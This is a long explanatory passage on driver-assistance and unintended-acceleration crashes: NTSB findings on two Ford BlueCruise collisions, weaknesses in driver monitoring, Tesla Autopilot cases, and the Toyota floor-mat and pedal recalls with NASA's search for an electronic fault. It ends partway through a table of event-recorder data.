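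The car's monitoring system also rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds, because each glance at the road restarted the count. None of his looks at the screen lasted two seconds, the maximum in US design guidelines for in-car electronics, but his looks back at the road were too short. The NTSB estimated from the alerts and the final five seconds that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It also cited laboratory research in which people shown brief clips of traffic missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

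### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E with BlueCruise through a work zone on Interstate 95. She was going about 72 mph where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and both men died. At least one of them was standing on the road.

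The camera system recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb around its edge.

Investigators tested whether the camera system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. They put a volunteer in another Mach-E, matched the driver's position and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have used her phone without getting an alert. It couldn't examine the phone, and the phone records show no call or text in progress at the time of the crash, so it described phone use only as likely.

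She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter when she crashed, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but couldn't show when she had used it. The Associated Press reported in *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026) that she was awaiting trial in March 2026 on charges of homicide by drunk driving.

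The road curved, so at 71 mph the Ford's driver could have seen the Elantra for at most about five seconds, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. Another car had swerved around the Elantra shortly before and may have hidden it for part of that time, but investigators couldn't tell because the Ford's record of the traffic ahead began only two seconds before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver going 45 mph would probably have had time to react. It also concluded that the Ford's driver, at her actual speed, had an adequate opportunity to notice the hazard and begin to avoid it. The second conclusion is less certain because nobody knows whether, or for how long, the other car hid the Elantra from her.

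### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

On March 31, 2026, the NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also listed two contributing factors. The automation couldn't detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda may have stopped there because its driver was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

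In Philadelphia, it found that the crash was caused by the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It named her speed as a contributing factor. It also blamed Ford for not properly connecting BlueCruise to its speed-limit system, which could have restricted the car's speed in the work zone. That system was optional and let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so she could have been going 65 mph even with it on.

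The NTSB can't make rules for cars, so it addressed its six new recommendations to others. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for partial automation that cover complacency, misuse and maximum speeds. Three recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. They asked it to require manufacturers to:

- record what the automation and its alerts were doing before a crash;
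- have cars notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes; and
- install driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements to its driver monitoring, to stop drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off, and to set tighter limits on speeding. It also repeated an older recommendation that NHTSA require new cars to detect drunk drivers.

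The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, already expects the best-rated ones to have monitoring like that proposed, which warns a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30 and restarts that count only after a two-second look at the road. The San Antonio driver would have met the conditions for a warning. But he had already received two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen after each, so it isn't clear that another would have saved the Honda's driver.

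Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores. This is consistent with the NTSB's findings but doesn't answer its main criticism, that BlueCruise worked as designed and the design let inattentive drivers continue. Ford also noted that one of the drivers was drunk. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on the hearing. At that time, NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise.

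### The Tesla investigations and verdicts

The NTSB had earlier investigated four crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, the company's partial automation, in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and Culver City and Mountain View, California. Each time, it found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and was inattentive or distracted as a result. In the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall two million vehicles to add safeguards. Juries in other Autopilot cases have disagreed about the company's share of the blame. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo,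 Florida. The driver had been looking for a phone he had dropped and had his foot on the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

### What accident reports can't settle

The first problem with accident reports is hindsight. Investigators know that a stopped Honda was in the middle lane, so a driver who looked at a screen for 1.6 seconds seems reckless. To the driver, the highway seemed empty, and he had probably looked at the screen many times before without harm. The NTSB acknowledged that drivers wouldn't expect a stopped car there at that hour and that it is hard to tell quickly that a car ahead isn't moving. This makes his inattention easier to understand but doesn't excuse it, because he was supposed to be watching for such surprises.

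Hindsight also affects how investigators identify overreliance. For San Antonio, the NTSB inferred it from the short glances, the two alerts and the driver's familiarity with BlueCruise. The inference is reasonable, but the same evidence could come from someone who looks at screens too much in any car. Investigators had no record of how he drove without automation, which they would need to tell the difference. In one simulator experiment that the NTSB cited, people driving by hand also reacted more slowly to hazards, and crashed more, after looking at an in-car display for over 1.6 seconds.

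The evidence about the Philadelphia driver is weaker still. The NTSB couldn't interview her and had no information about how well she knew BlueCruise, yet it stated elsewhere in the report that lack of familiarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It also found signs of overreliance in how she probably held her phone, assuming she held it that way to avoid alerts. She may have, but people also hold phones that way in cars with no driver-monitoring camera.

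Alcohol is an obvious alternative explanation. In 2023, 12,429 people in the US died in crashes involving a drunk driver, and most of those drivers were driving by hand. A driver with her blood alcohol level might have hit the Elantra even without automation. The automation could still have contributed by allowing her to hold a phone with both hands at 72 mph. The Associated Press reports that NTSB members were concerned that some people use these systems after drinking because they think the systems will help them drive. A single crash can't show whether the systems make drunk drivers safer, by keeping them in their lane, or more dangerous, by encouraging them to drive.

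The biggest gap is that nobody counts the faults that supervisors catch. If an officer on another ship noticed a failed GPS antenna and fixed it, there was no accident to investigate. For cars, there is some indirect evidence. According to The Wall Street Journal, NHTSA has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated features, and Ford says that about three dozen of these involved a crash, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise. By Ford's count, then, most of the problems ended without a crash, in some cases probably because the driver stepped in. But the reports come from people who chose to complain, and many of the problems may have been harmless.

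The NTSB's cases involving partial automation are all crashes in which the driver failed to respond to a hazard, so they are weak evidence of how most drivers behave.

Drivers' own accounts aren't reliable either. In May 2025, a Ford F-150 pickup hit a guardrail near Toledo, Ohio, and rolled over. The driver said the truck had accelerated when he tapped the brakes, and he later blamed the cruise control. Ford told NHTSA that the truck's data showed he had turned off the cruise control before the crash and had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Ford has an interest in that conclusion, but without the data, investigators would have had only the driver's account.

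### Whether partial automation makes driving safer overall

A system can cause some crashes through complacency and still prevent more than it causes, since it might, for example, keep tired drivers in their lane. Researchers can measure the net effect by comparing crash rates. In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. After she adjusted for other differences, such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation didn't have lower crash rates. The IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. Associated Press quotes Homendy making the same point and contrasting these systems with automatic emergency braking, which has proved effective at reducing traffic deaths.

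Cicchino compared cars that had partial automation, not miles driven with it turned on, so her result doesn't show that the feature has no effect. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it halved the crash rate during those miles, the car's total crash rate would fall by only 5%, which is hard to detect. A 50% increase in crashes while it was on would be equally hard to detect. The cars in the study were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems steer for longer without interruption, so both the benefits and the distraction may be greater now.

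Manufacturers often quote miles driven instead. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise had safely covered more than half a billion miles. The NTSB counted 35 crashes that Ford had reported to NHTSA by December 2025 as involving partial automation, three of them fatal. Three fatal crashes in 500 million miles would be 0.6 per 100 million, compared with about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles across all US roads, so BlueCruise might seem about twice as safe.

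That comparison is misleading because hands-free BlueCruise works only on highways with no intersections, which have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Three crashes are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Ford's count may also be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the crashes that manufacturers have reported to NHTSA as involving partial automation, largely because its cars automatically send crash data to the company. Most other manufacturers rely on customers, police or journalists to tell them about crashes. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't show the full extent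 of these crashes, so it can't be used to rank manufacturers or to compare partial automation with driving by hand.

Ford also told the Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. This may be true, but the on-road studies found that drivers pay less attention when the car steers itself, so a fair comparison has to include distracted drivers.

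## The Toyota recalls: what failed in the cars and why drivers could not stop them

The drivers in the Ford crashes apparently never noticed the stopped cars in front of them. In the best-documented Toyota crash, the people in the car knew for at least 50 seconds that it was out of control, and the driver braked so long that the brake pads melted. Toyota has acknowledged two mechanical defects that can cause unintended acceleration. A floor mat can hold the accelerator pedal down, and friction can make the pedal stick. People dispute whether the software or sensors could also cause unintended acceleration.

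### How a floor mat traps a pedal

Toyota sold a thick rubber "all-weather" floor mat as an accessory for its Camry and Lexus ES 350 sedans. Two hooks on the floor fit through holes in the mat to hold it in place. If nobody fastens them, the mat can slide forward under the accelerator. When the driver presses the pedal to the floor, it can catch in a groove in the mat and stay down after the driver lifts their foot. The electronic throttle then works as designed. Its sensors correctly detect that the pedal is fully down, so the computer keeps the throttle wide open.

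NHTSA investigated this problem two years before the San Diego crash. The *ODI Resume* (2007), the summary that closed the investigation, reports 49 complaints, ten crashes and one death. In July 2007, a driver in California reportedly traveled at over 100 mph for about eight miles before hitting two vehicles, and the occupant of one of them died. Owners told NHTSA that nobody had properly explained the danger. The most common reason they gave for a loose mat was that the car had come that way.

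NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration* describes the tests of an ES 350 and the survey of owners that the agency carried out as part of the investigation. Of the 1,986 owners surveyed, 600 replied, and 59 of them reported unintended acceleration. That is 10% of those who replied, but owners who had been frightened by an incident were probably more likely to reply. If none of the owners who didn't reply had experienced it, the share would be 3%, which is still high for something so dangerous, although some of the 59 incidents may have been mild.

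In September 2007, Toyota recalled 55,000 floor mats. It didn't know which cars had them, so it planned to write to about 750,000 owners. The recall changed the mat but not the pedal. Safety Research & Strategies' *Update Report* (2014), which is highly critical of Toyota, argues that the company could have installed brake override then but chose a limited mat recall instead. Brake override is software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down, so it would have helped no matter what was holding the pedal.

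After the San Diego crash, Toyota said that floor mats can interfere with the pedal in any make of car. This is true, and NHTSA had made the same point in 2007. In 2008, NHTSA looked at 12 complaints about another company's mats in cars from five manufacturers. No combination of car and mat had more than one complaint, and none involved a crash. The 49 complaints about two closely related Toyota models look much more like a problem with a particular pedal and mat.

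### The crash near San Diego

On August 28, 2009, a Lexus dealer lent Mark Saylor a 2009 ES 350 while it serviced his own Lexus. Saylor was a California Highway Patrol officer who inspected school buses and tow trucks for safety. At about 6:30 that evening, he was off duty and driving north on State Route 125 with his wife, their 13-year-old daughter and his brother-in-law.

The most detailed official account is the San Diego County Sheriff's Department's narrative of its investigation, which Sergeant Scott Hill sent to NHTSA in December 2009. One driver saw the Lexus going unusually slowly, at 45 to 50 mph, and then moving onto the shoulder. Another saw it on the shoulder at about 25 mph, with its hazard lights flashing and a puff of dark smoke near the front. Within about a minute, it passed both of them at very high speed. The speeds and times are estimates, and the witnesses gave their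 statements days later, but their accounts suggest that Saylor slowed the car a great deal before he lost his brakes.

His brother-in-law called 911. The San Diego Union-Tribune reported that in the 50-second recording he said the accelerator was stuck, they were going 120 mph, and "there's no brakes". The freeway ended half a mile ahead. The dispatcher asked if they could turn the car off, but he didn't answer. Investigators calculated a speed of at least 113 mph from the time the car took to get from a landmark he named to the first impact. The Lexus hit a Ford Explorer at the intersection where the freeway ended, went through a fence, hit an embankment and landed in a dry riverbed, where it burned. All four people in the Lexus died.

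Saylor passed a ramp to another freeway shortly before the crash, and investigators considered whether he could have taken it. A NHTSA engineer estimated the radius of the ramp's curve at 1,000 feet and the car's sideways grip at 0.78g. At those values, the car could have held the curve at up to 107 mph. At 120 mph, the Lexus would have needed 0.96g, so it would have slid into the barrier.

The sheriff's investigators found a rubber mat made for a Lexus SUV on the driver's side, with neither hook fastened. The fire had fused the accelerator pedal to the mat's upper right corner. The brake surfaces were burned and melted, as happens after long, hard braking. The dealer said that an SUV mat wouldn't fit the sedan, so investigators tried one in a new ES 350. It fit, and each time a sergeant pressed the accelerator by hand, the accelerator caught on the mat and stayed down.

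Automotive Fleet (2009) quotes NHTSA's inspectors as saying that the pedal's lever "is not hinged and has no means for relieving forces caused by interferences". A pedal with a second hinge might fold and slip free. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Toyota crash detailed* reports that the design could increase the risk of a mat obstructing the pedal.

The most convincing evidence comes from a customer who had borrowed the same car earlier that week. He accelerated hard to merge ahead of a truck, lifted his foot, and the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 mph. He braked steadily, pressed the ignition button a few times without effect, and slowed to 25 or 30 mph on the shoulder, where he managed to shift into neutral and stop. He looked down and saw the pedal stuck under the mat. He said he told the dealer's receptionist that the mat had probably caused it and that she needed to tell someone. She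 first told investigators that she had never received a complaint about a loaner car, but later remembered one about a mat that "made the car go full throttle". Three days after he returned the car, the dealer lent it to Saylor.

The sheriff's department concluded that the mat had trapped the pedal, but said it could not explore other causes because of the damage to the car. Toyota's technicians couldn't read the event data recorder, which stores speed and pedal signals from before a crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat’s role in fatal Toyota crash* emphasized this uncertainty. The fused pedal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the impact could have pushed the mat forward before the fire melted the two together. But the earlier customer saw the mat holding the pedal in the same car, which makes any other explanation much less likely.

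### The sticking pedal and the recalls

The second defect was in the accelerator pedal itself. In an older car, drag from the accelerator cable helps the driver hold the pedal steady. An electronic pedal has no cable, so manufacturers build in parts that rub together as the pedal moves. A spring pushes the pedal back up, but if the friction becomes stronger than the spring, the pedal stays where it is. In some Toyota pedals, wear could increase the friction under certain conditions, making the pedal harder to press, slower to return or, in the worst case, stuck partway down.

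A sticking pedal is usually less dangerous than a trapped one. Toyota said that the sticking developed gradually, so the driver might notice that the pedal felt wrong. The pedal also stuck only partway down, and brakes can overcome a partly open throttle much more easily than a fully open one.

| Date | Reason for the recall | Size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | Rubber mats could trap the pedal | 55,000 mats in the US |
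| October and November 2009 | Mats could trap the pedal | 3.8 million US vehicles, later about 4.2 million |
| January 21, 2010 | Pedals could stick | 2.3 million US vehicles |
| January 27, 2010 | Mats could trap the pedal | 1.1 million more US vehicles |
| January 29, 2010 | Pedals could stick | About 1.8 million vehicles in Europe and China |
| February 2011 | Mats or other parts of the floor could trap the pedal | 2.2 million more US vehicles |

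Many vehicles had both problems (about 1.7 million in the US by late January 2010), so adding up the rows would count them twice. Toyota recalled more than 12 million vehicles worldwide for these and other safety problems between the fall of 2009 and February 2011, according to Thomas's Associated Press report *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas*.

Toyota was slow to describe the problem as a defect in its cars. In an October 5, 2009 letter to NHTSA, it agreed to treat the campaign as a recall but wrote that it had not determined that the vehicles contained a "safety-related defect". In November, it told owners that NHTSA had repeatedly investigated and found no defect except the risk from an unsecured or incompatible mat. NHTSA publicly called this statement "inaccurate and misleading" and said that removing the mats was only a temporary measure.

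### Fines, admissions and the death toll

US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of identifying it. In April 2010, Toyota agreed to pay $16.4 million, then the largest fine of its kind, for reporting the sticking pedals late. Thomas reports that by February 2011, Toyota had paid $48.8 million for its handling of three recalls.

In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay a much larger penalty, $1.2 billion, to settle a criminal investigation by the Justice Department. According to East County Magazine's *Saylor Case Against Lexus Dealership Settles*, the investigation revealed a cover-up of safety problems. Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years.

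As part of the deal, Toyota admitted that it had misled customers about both defects. In 2009 it assured the public that it had dealt with the root cause of unintended acceleration, although it knew it hadn't recalled some models whose pedals a mat could trap just as easily. It also hid the sticking pedal problem from NHTSA. These admissions make Toyota's statements from that period harder to trust, but they concern mats and pedals, so they don't show that the electronics were faulty.

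By February 2011, NHTSA had received about 3,000 reports of sudden acceleration in Toyotas over the previous decade, including allegations of 93 deaths. It had confirmed five of those deaths, probably the four near San Diego and the one in July 2007.

The two figures measure different things. Anyone can file a complaint with NHTSA, and an allegation means only that someone blamed the car. The number of alleged deaths was 21 in January 2010, reached 37 soon after the sticking-pedal recall and was 93 a year later. That many new deaths in a year is unlikely, so people were probably reporting older crashes after seeing the news. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), a study of Toyota's throttle that NHTSA commissioned, also found that complaints increased with publicity.

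Some of the late reports may still be correct, since a family might not have suspected the car until they read about the recalls. Confirming a death also requires physical evidence, which a crash at 100 mph can destroy. The five confirmed deaths are therefore a minimum, while the figure of 93 includes deaths that were only alleged.

### Why a driver who knows may still fail

A driver can regain control of a car with a stuck accelerator by braking, shifting into neutral or switching off the engine, but NASA and NHTSA found that features of the Toyotas could make each method fail.

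Braking can fail to stop a car whose throttle is stuck open because the brakes rely on help from the engine. When the throttle is mostly closed, the engine sucks against it and creates a partial vacuum. A device called a booster uses this vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot by about five, and a reservoir stores enough for a few uses. When the throttle is wide open, air flows in freely and there is little vacuum to refill the reservoir. The driver uses up some of the stored vacuum each time they release the brake pedal, so after two or three presses there is typically none left. Drivers therefore lose the booster's help if they pump the brakes, as many people learned to do on slippery roads before antilock brakes, but keep it if they press once and hold.

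At NASA's request, NHTSA measured how well a driver can slow a car without the brake booster. A 2005 Camry with a six-cylinder engine, traveling at up to 30 mph with the throttle open as far as 35 degrees, slowed at 0.25g when the driver pressed the brake with 112 pounds of force. Federal limits require at least that much deceleration with no more than that much force. At 0.25g, a car loses about 5.5 mph every second, so it would stop from 30 mph in about 120 feet.

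This test was much easier than what Saylor faced. The Camry's throttle opens to 84 degrees, and a trapped pedal can hold it there. A car at 120 mph has 16 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and the brakes have to turn all of it into heat while the engine keeps adding more. When NHTSA tested the ES 350 with a trapped pedal in 2007, stopping took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal instead of the normal 30, and more than 1,000 feet instead of less than 200. A strong driver could press that hard for a moment, but has to keep it up until the car stops. If the car keeps going, the brakes overheat and lose even more power.

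Shifting into neutral disconnects the engine from the wheels, but neutral could be hard to find. Some of the cars had a sport-shift gate, a second slot beside the normal one where the driver pushes the lever toward a plus sign to shift up a gear. The "+" and the "N" are often close together, so a driver who grabs the lever in a panic can pull it into the sport slot and push toward the plus sign while trying to reach neutral.

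In the ES 350, the driver switched off the engine with a button and had to hold it down for three seconds if the car was moving. At 113 mph, a car covers about 500 feet in that time. The delay was also a precaution, in case someone pressed the button by mistake. A short press always works when parking, so frightened drivers pressed the button briefly, over and over, out of habit.

Few owners knew about the delay. NHTSA found that the 2007 owner's manual didn't mention it. The manual in Saylor's car, which had the same kind of button, did explain it, but the sheriff's department judged it unlikely that he knew. The manual also warned that switching off the engine could affect the brakes and steering, which might discourage a driver who knew about the delay from doing so.

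NASA also described a gradual loss of the cues that drivers use to know what their car is doing. Manufacturers have made engines quieter, so a driver may not hear the engine racing. They also put matching pads on the brake and accelerator, which makes the pedals harder to tell apart by feel, and pedal positions vary between models. These changes probably matter most when a driver presses the wrong pedal. Saylor and his passengers clearly knew that the car was accelerating.

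NASA based this part of its report on published research, complaints and its own reasoning. It didn't test drivers in a car with a stuck pedal, so it couldn't say how often each obstacle was decisive. Survivors' accounts give a few hints. The earlier driver of Saylor's loaner didn't pump the brakes, which probably kept the booster working until he could find neutral. He thought the sport slot would be hard to enter by accident, because the driver has to pull the lever to the left. Jeffrey Pepski, whose ES 350 ran away in Minnesota in February 2009, pressed the brake with both feet but only slowed the car. He eventually shifted into neutral and turned off the engine. Toyota blamed an out-of-place mat and, according to NHTSA's notice on his case, found excessive wear on his brakes.

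Nobody knows exactly what Saylor tried. Investigators found the shift lever in drive. The impacts would have pushed it forward, out of drive, so he probably hadn't found neutral, although someone in the car could have moved the lever afterwards. His brakes may also have been weaker already, because the earlier customer had braked hard in the same car.

### Reshaped pedals, brake override and the rules

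In October 2009, a Toyota spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the company was considering a new pedal shape and brake override software, which cuts the power when the driver brakes (*Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*). Toyota announced both in November. Dealers shaved the accelerator pedals to leave more room above the floor, replaced the thick mats with thinner ones, and began adding brake override to recalled Camrys and ES 350s in January 2010. They inserted a small piece of steel in the sticking pedals to reduce friction. Some owners still reported problems after the repair, and investigators found that some dealers had done it incorrectly.

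Brake override removes several of the obstacles. Once the computer closes the throttle, the engine no longer works against the brakes and the booster regains its vacuum. The driver doesn't have to find neutral or know to hold the power button for three seconds. Electronic throttle control makes brake override fairly cheap to add, because the computer already moves the throttle valve.

NHTSA had seen something similar by accident in the 2007 tests. When the driver swerved hard enough to trigger the ES 350's stability control, which helps prevent skids, the car briefly closed the throttle even though the pedal was still trapped. Vacuum returned quickly and the brakes became much stronger, until stability control switched off and the throttle opened again. The car could therefore already override a trapped pedal, but only during a skid.

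Toyota began putting brake override in its new vehicles, but the US government has been slower to require it. Bills in Congress that would have made it mandatory failed in 2010. In February 2011, Thomas reported that NHTSA was considering rules on brake override and keyless ignition. NHTSA proposed a brake-override rule in April 2012, but more than a decade later it still hadn't issued a final version. Most manufacturers had adopted the feature anyway, so the delay matters less in practice, but without a rule they can decide for themselves how well it has to work.

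Brake override does nothing for a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, because the computer gets no signal from the brake. In 2024, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules adopted a standard for systems that address this mistake. They detect an obstacle close to a stationary car and limit the engine's power if the driver floors the accelerator. Japan plans to require such systems in new models of cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028. The systems are designed for parking lots and driveways, so they wouldn't help a driver whose pedal is trapped on a freeway.

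## The dispute over an electronic cause in the Toyota cars

Floor mats and sticking pedals explain some of the Toyota incidents, but most of the people who complained said their cars had surged at low speed, often in a parking lot. Mechanics usually found nothing wrong afterwards. NHTSA concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, while many owners, their lawyers and some software engineers blamed the electronic throttle.

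### What the complaints can show

According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the agency received 426,911 complaints about all makes of car between January 2000 and early March 2010. A keyword search found 19,269 that might involve unintended acceleration. After reading them, staff kept about 9,700 complaints involving cars from model years 1998 to 2010 (NASA, using the same data, counted 9,698). Of these, 3,054 were about Toyotas.

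Toyotas account for 31% of the complaints. This large share isn't evidence of an electronic fault, because the count includes trapped and sticking pedals and because publicity greatly increased the number of complaints. About 71% of the complaints about Toyotas arrived after the floor mat recall of October 2009, and 43% arrived in February and March 2010 alone, when Congress was holding hearings. Over the decade, people filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the event. During the publicity of early 2010, only 42% of acceleration complaints were that recent, and 26% concerned events more than a year old.

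A better test of the electronics is to compare cars from before and after Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, which it first used in the Camry in the 2002 model year. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints. Some models had a small increase, some had no change, and some had a slight decline. This is good evidence against a serious defect common to all of Toyota's electronic throttles, but weaker evidence against a defect in one model's engine computer.

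The Camry fits the electronic theory better than the other models. NHTSA had 110 complaints about Camrys from model years 1998 to 2001, which had a throttle cable, and 544 about those from 2002 to 2006, which didn't. That is about four times as many per model year. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since the oldest cars had already been on the road for about two years when the count began, and publicity in 2004 and 2010 concerned the newer ones. But NHTSA also thought the model changes might be relevant, because complaint rates were somewhat higher for the first year of each new Camry design. A new design changes the pedals and seating as well as the electronics, so the higher rates don't show which of them mattered.

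Where NHTSA could tell how fast a Toyota was going when the unintended acceleration began, the speed was under 15 mph in 68% of complaints and 85% of crashes. For all other manufacturers combined, the figures were about 70% and 83%. A flaw in Toyota's software would be unlikely to produce the same pattern as other companies' cars, many of which had no electronic throttle.

Many of these drivers also said that they had pressed the brake from the start and that it did nothing. The brakes on Saylor's Lexus near San Diego overheated, but that takes a long run at high speed. In a parking lot, the booster fully assists the first press of the brake, and NHTSA found in tests that this could overcome full engine power. NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes. For an electronic fault to explain these incidents, the throttle would therefore have to open and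 the brakes fail at the same moment, and both would have to work normally afterwards.

Complaints alone can't exclude that, however, and NHTSA's way of sorting them was partly circular. It treated a claim of brake failure at low speed as a sign of driver error, so it would have classified a real electronic fault as driver error if the driver described it in the same words.

### NASA's search for a fault

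NASA looked for a fault directly. It had access to the throttle system's design, and NHTSA bought cars from owners who had complained, so that engineers could take measurements and dissect parts.

The accelerator pedal has two sensors. Each sends the engine computer a voltage that rises as the driver presses the pedal, and the computer continually compares the two. If one signal fails, the car enters a "limp home" mode, in which the throttle opens to at most about 18 degrees, compared with 3 at idle and 84 when wide open, and closes when the driver brakes. If both signals fail, the engine stays at idle. As a separate safeguard, the computer cuts fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 rpm when either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, even if the throttle valve is open. When the computer detects a fault, it normally stores a diagnostic trouble code that mechanics can read.

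A pedal fault can therefore open the throttle wide only if its signals are close enough to those of a pressed pedal to pass these checks. NASA identified two hypothetical ways a large, unwanted throttle opening could happen without the car recording a fault code.

One possible electronic cause is a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors. Each fault has to create a stray current path with a resistance in a narrow range, and the two have to occur in the right order. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, told Congress that he could make some Toyotas accelerate by introducing faults on purpose. NASA confirmed that this was possible but thought it unlikely to happen by accident. If pairs of faults were occurring in ordinary cars, most would miss the narrow range and the computer would detect them, so dealers would see many more trouble codes than runaway cars. NHTSA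 found only 465 codes related to the pedal signals in warranty claims on 3.4 million Camrys, or 14 per 100,000 cars. It also checked records from 188 incidents in Toyotas with the newer type of sensor and found neither fault in any of them.

The argument from near misses is strong, but a *tin whisker* found in one pedal weakens it slightly. Tin whiskers are tiny crystals that can grow from a tin-plated surface and conduct electricity. This one connected the two sensor outputs in a pedal from the car of an owner who had complained. A second whisker of similar length had grown nearby without touching anything, and NASA found others in pedals that hadn't failed.

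NASA tested a 2005 Camry with the same electrical fault. When the fault began during driving, the warning light came on and the car went into limp-home mode. After a restart, pressing the pedal slowly made the car jump forward, and it could reach full throttle without the protection that closes the throttle during braking. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked, so the whisker couldn't produce a runaway car by itself, but it could cause the first of the two faults needed for one.

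The trouble code also did not return once someone had cleared it or disconnected the battery. A car could then carry the first fault with no record of it. The argument from near misses depends on this being rare. By early 2011, Toyota and government investigators had together found four pedals with whisker faults. Camrys from 2007 onward had a different sensor design that protected against whiskers, although its first fault could go undetected.

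NASA also examined whether a software fault could cause unintended acceleration. The main processor would have to open the throttle without any action by the driver, keep fuel and ignition working properly, store no fault code, and avoid detection by a second processor that monitors it. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, built models of the critical functions, and found no way for this to happen. It also tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposing them to electromagnetic interference well above the levels that certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

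A software search like this is better evidence than a road test would be. People reported unintended acceleration about once per 1.4 billion miles. A car driven nonstop at 60 mph would need about 2,700 years to cover that distance, so testers driving a few cars could not expect to see it happen. But software tools find only the kinds of error they are designed to detect. NASA concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, and it had to use special tools and inspect some code by hand because of Toyota's in-house coding style. It also noted that no method existed for capturing what the software was doing before an incident.

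NASA didn't find the electronics to be a likely cause of large throttle openings, but added that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out that caveat. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) quotes him as saying in February 2011, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." The evidence didn't support that much certainty, and the difference between the two statements later helped the lawyers who sued Toyota.

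### What the recorders stored

Event data recorders could test drivers' accounts without relying on anyone's memory. NHTSA received its first device for reading Toyota's recorders in March 2010. By early August its staff had inspected 58 crashes that someone had blamed on unintended acceleration, with these results:

| Finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
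| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Probable pedal misapplication | 39 |

Pedal misapplication means pressing the accelerator while believing it is the brake. Some drivers press both pedals at once. The mistake can last for several seconds, because a driver who feels the car surge may press harder on what they think is the brake. In July 2003 in Santa Monica, California, a driver who made this mistake traveled 750 feet, killing 10 people and injuring 63.

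In 29 of the 39 cases that NHTSA attributed to misapplication, the recorder showed no braking. In another six, the driver braked only in the last second or so. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 cases. Most of these incidents began at 15 mph or less, and 24 of the 39 drivers were 65 or older.

NHTSA (2011) published the raw readings. In one case, a 2007 Camry was turning into a parking space when it ran into a building:

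| Seconds before the record ended | Speed (mph) | Brake | Accelerator | Engine (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Off | Off | 400 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Off | Off | 400 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Off | Off | 400 |
| 2 | 0 | Off | Off | 1,200 |
| 1 | 7.5 | Off | Full | 2,000 |
| 0 | 9.9 | Off | Full | 2,400 |

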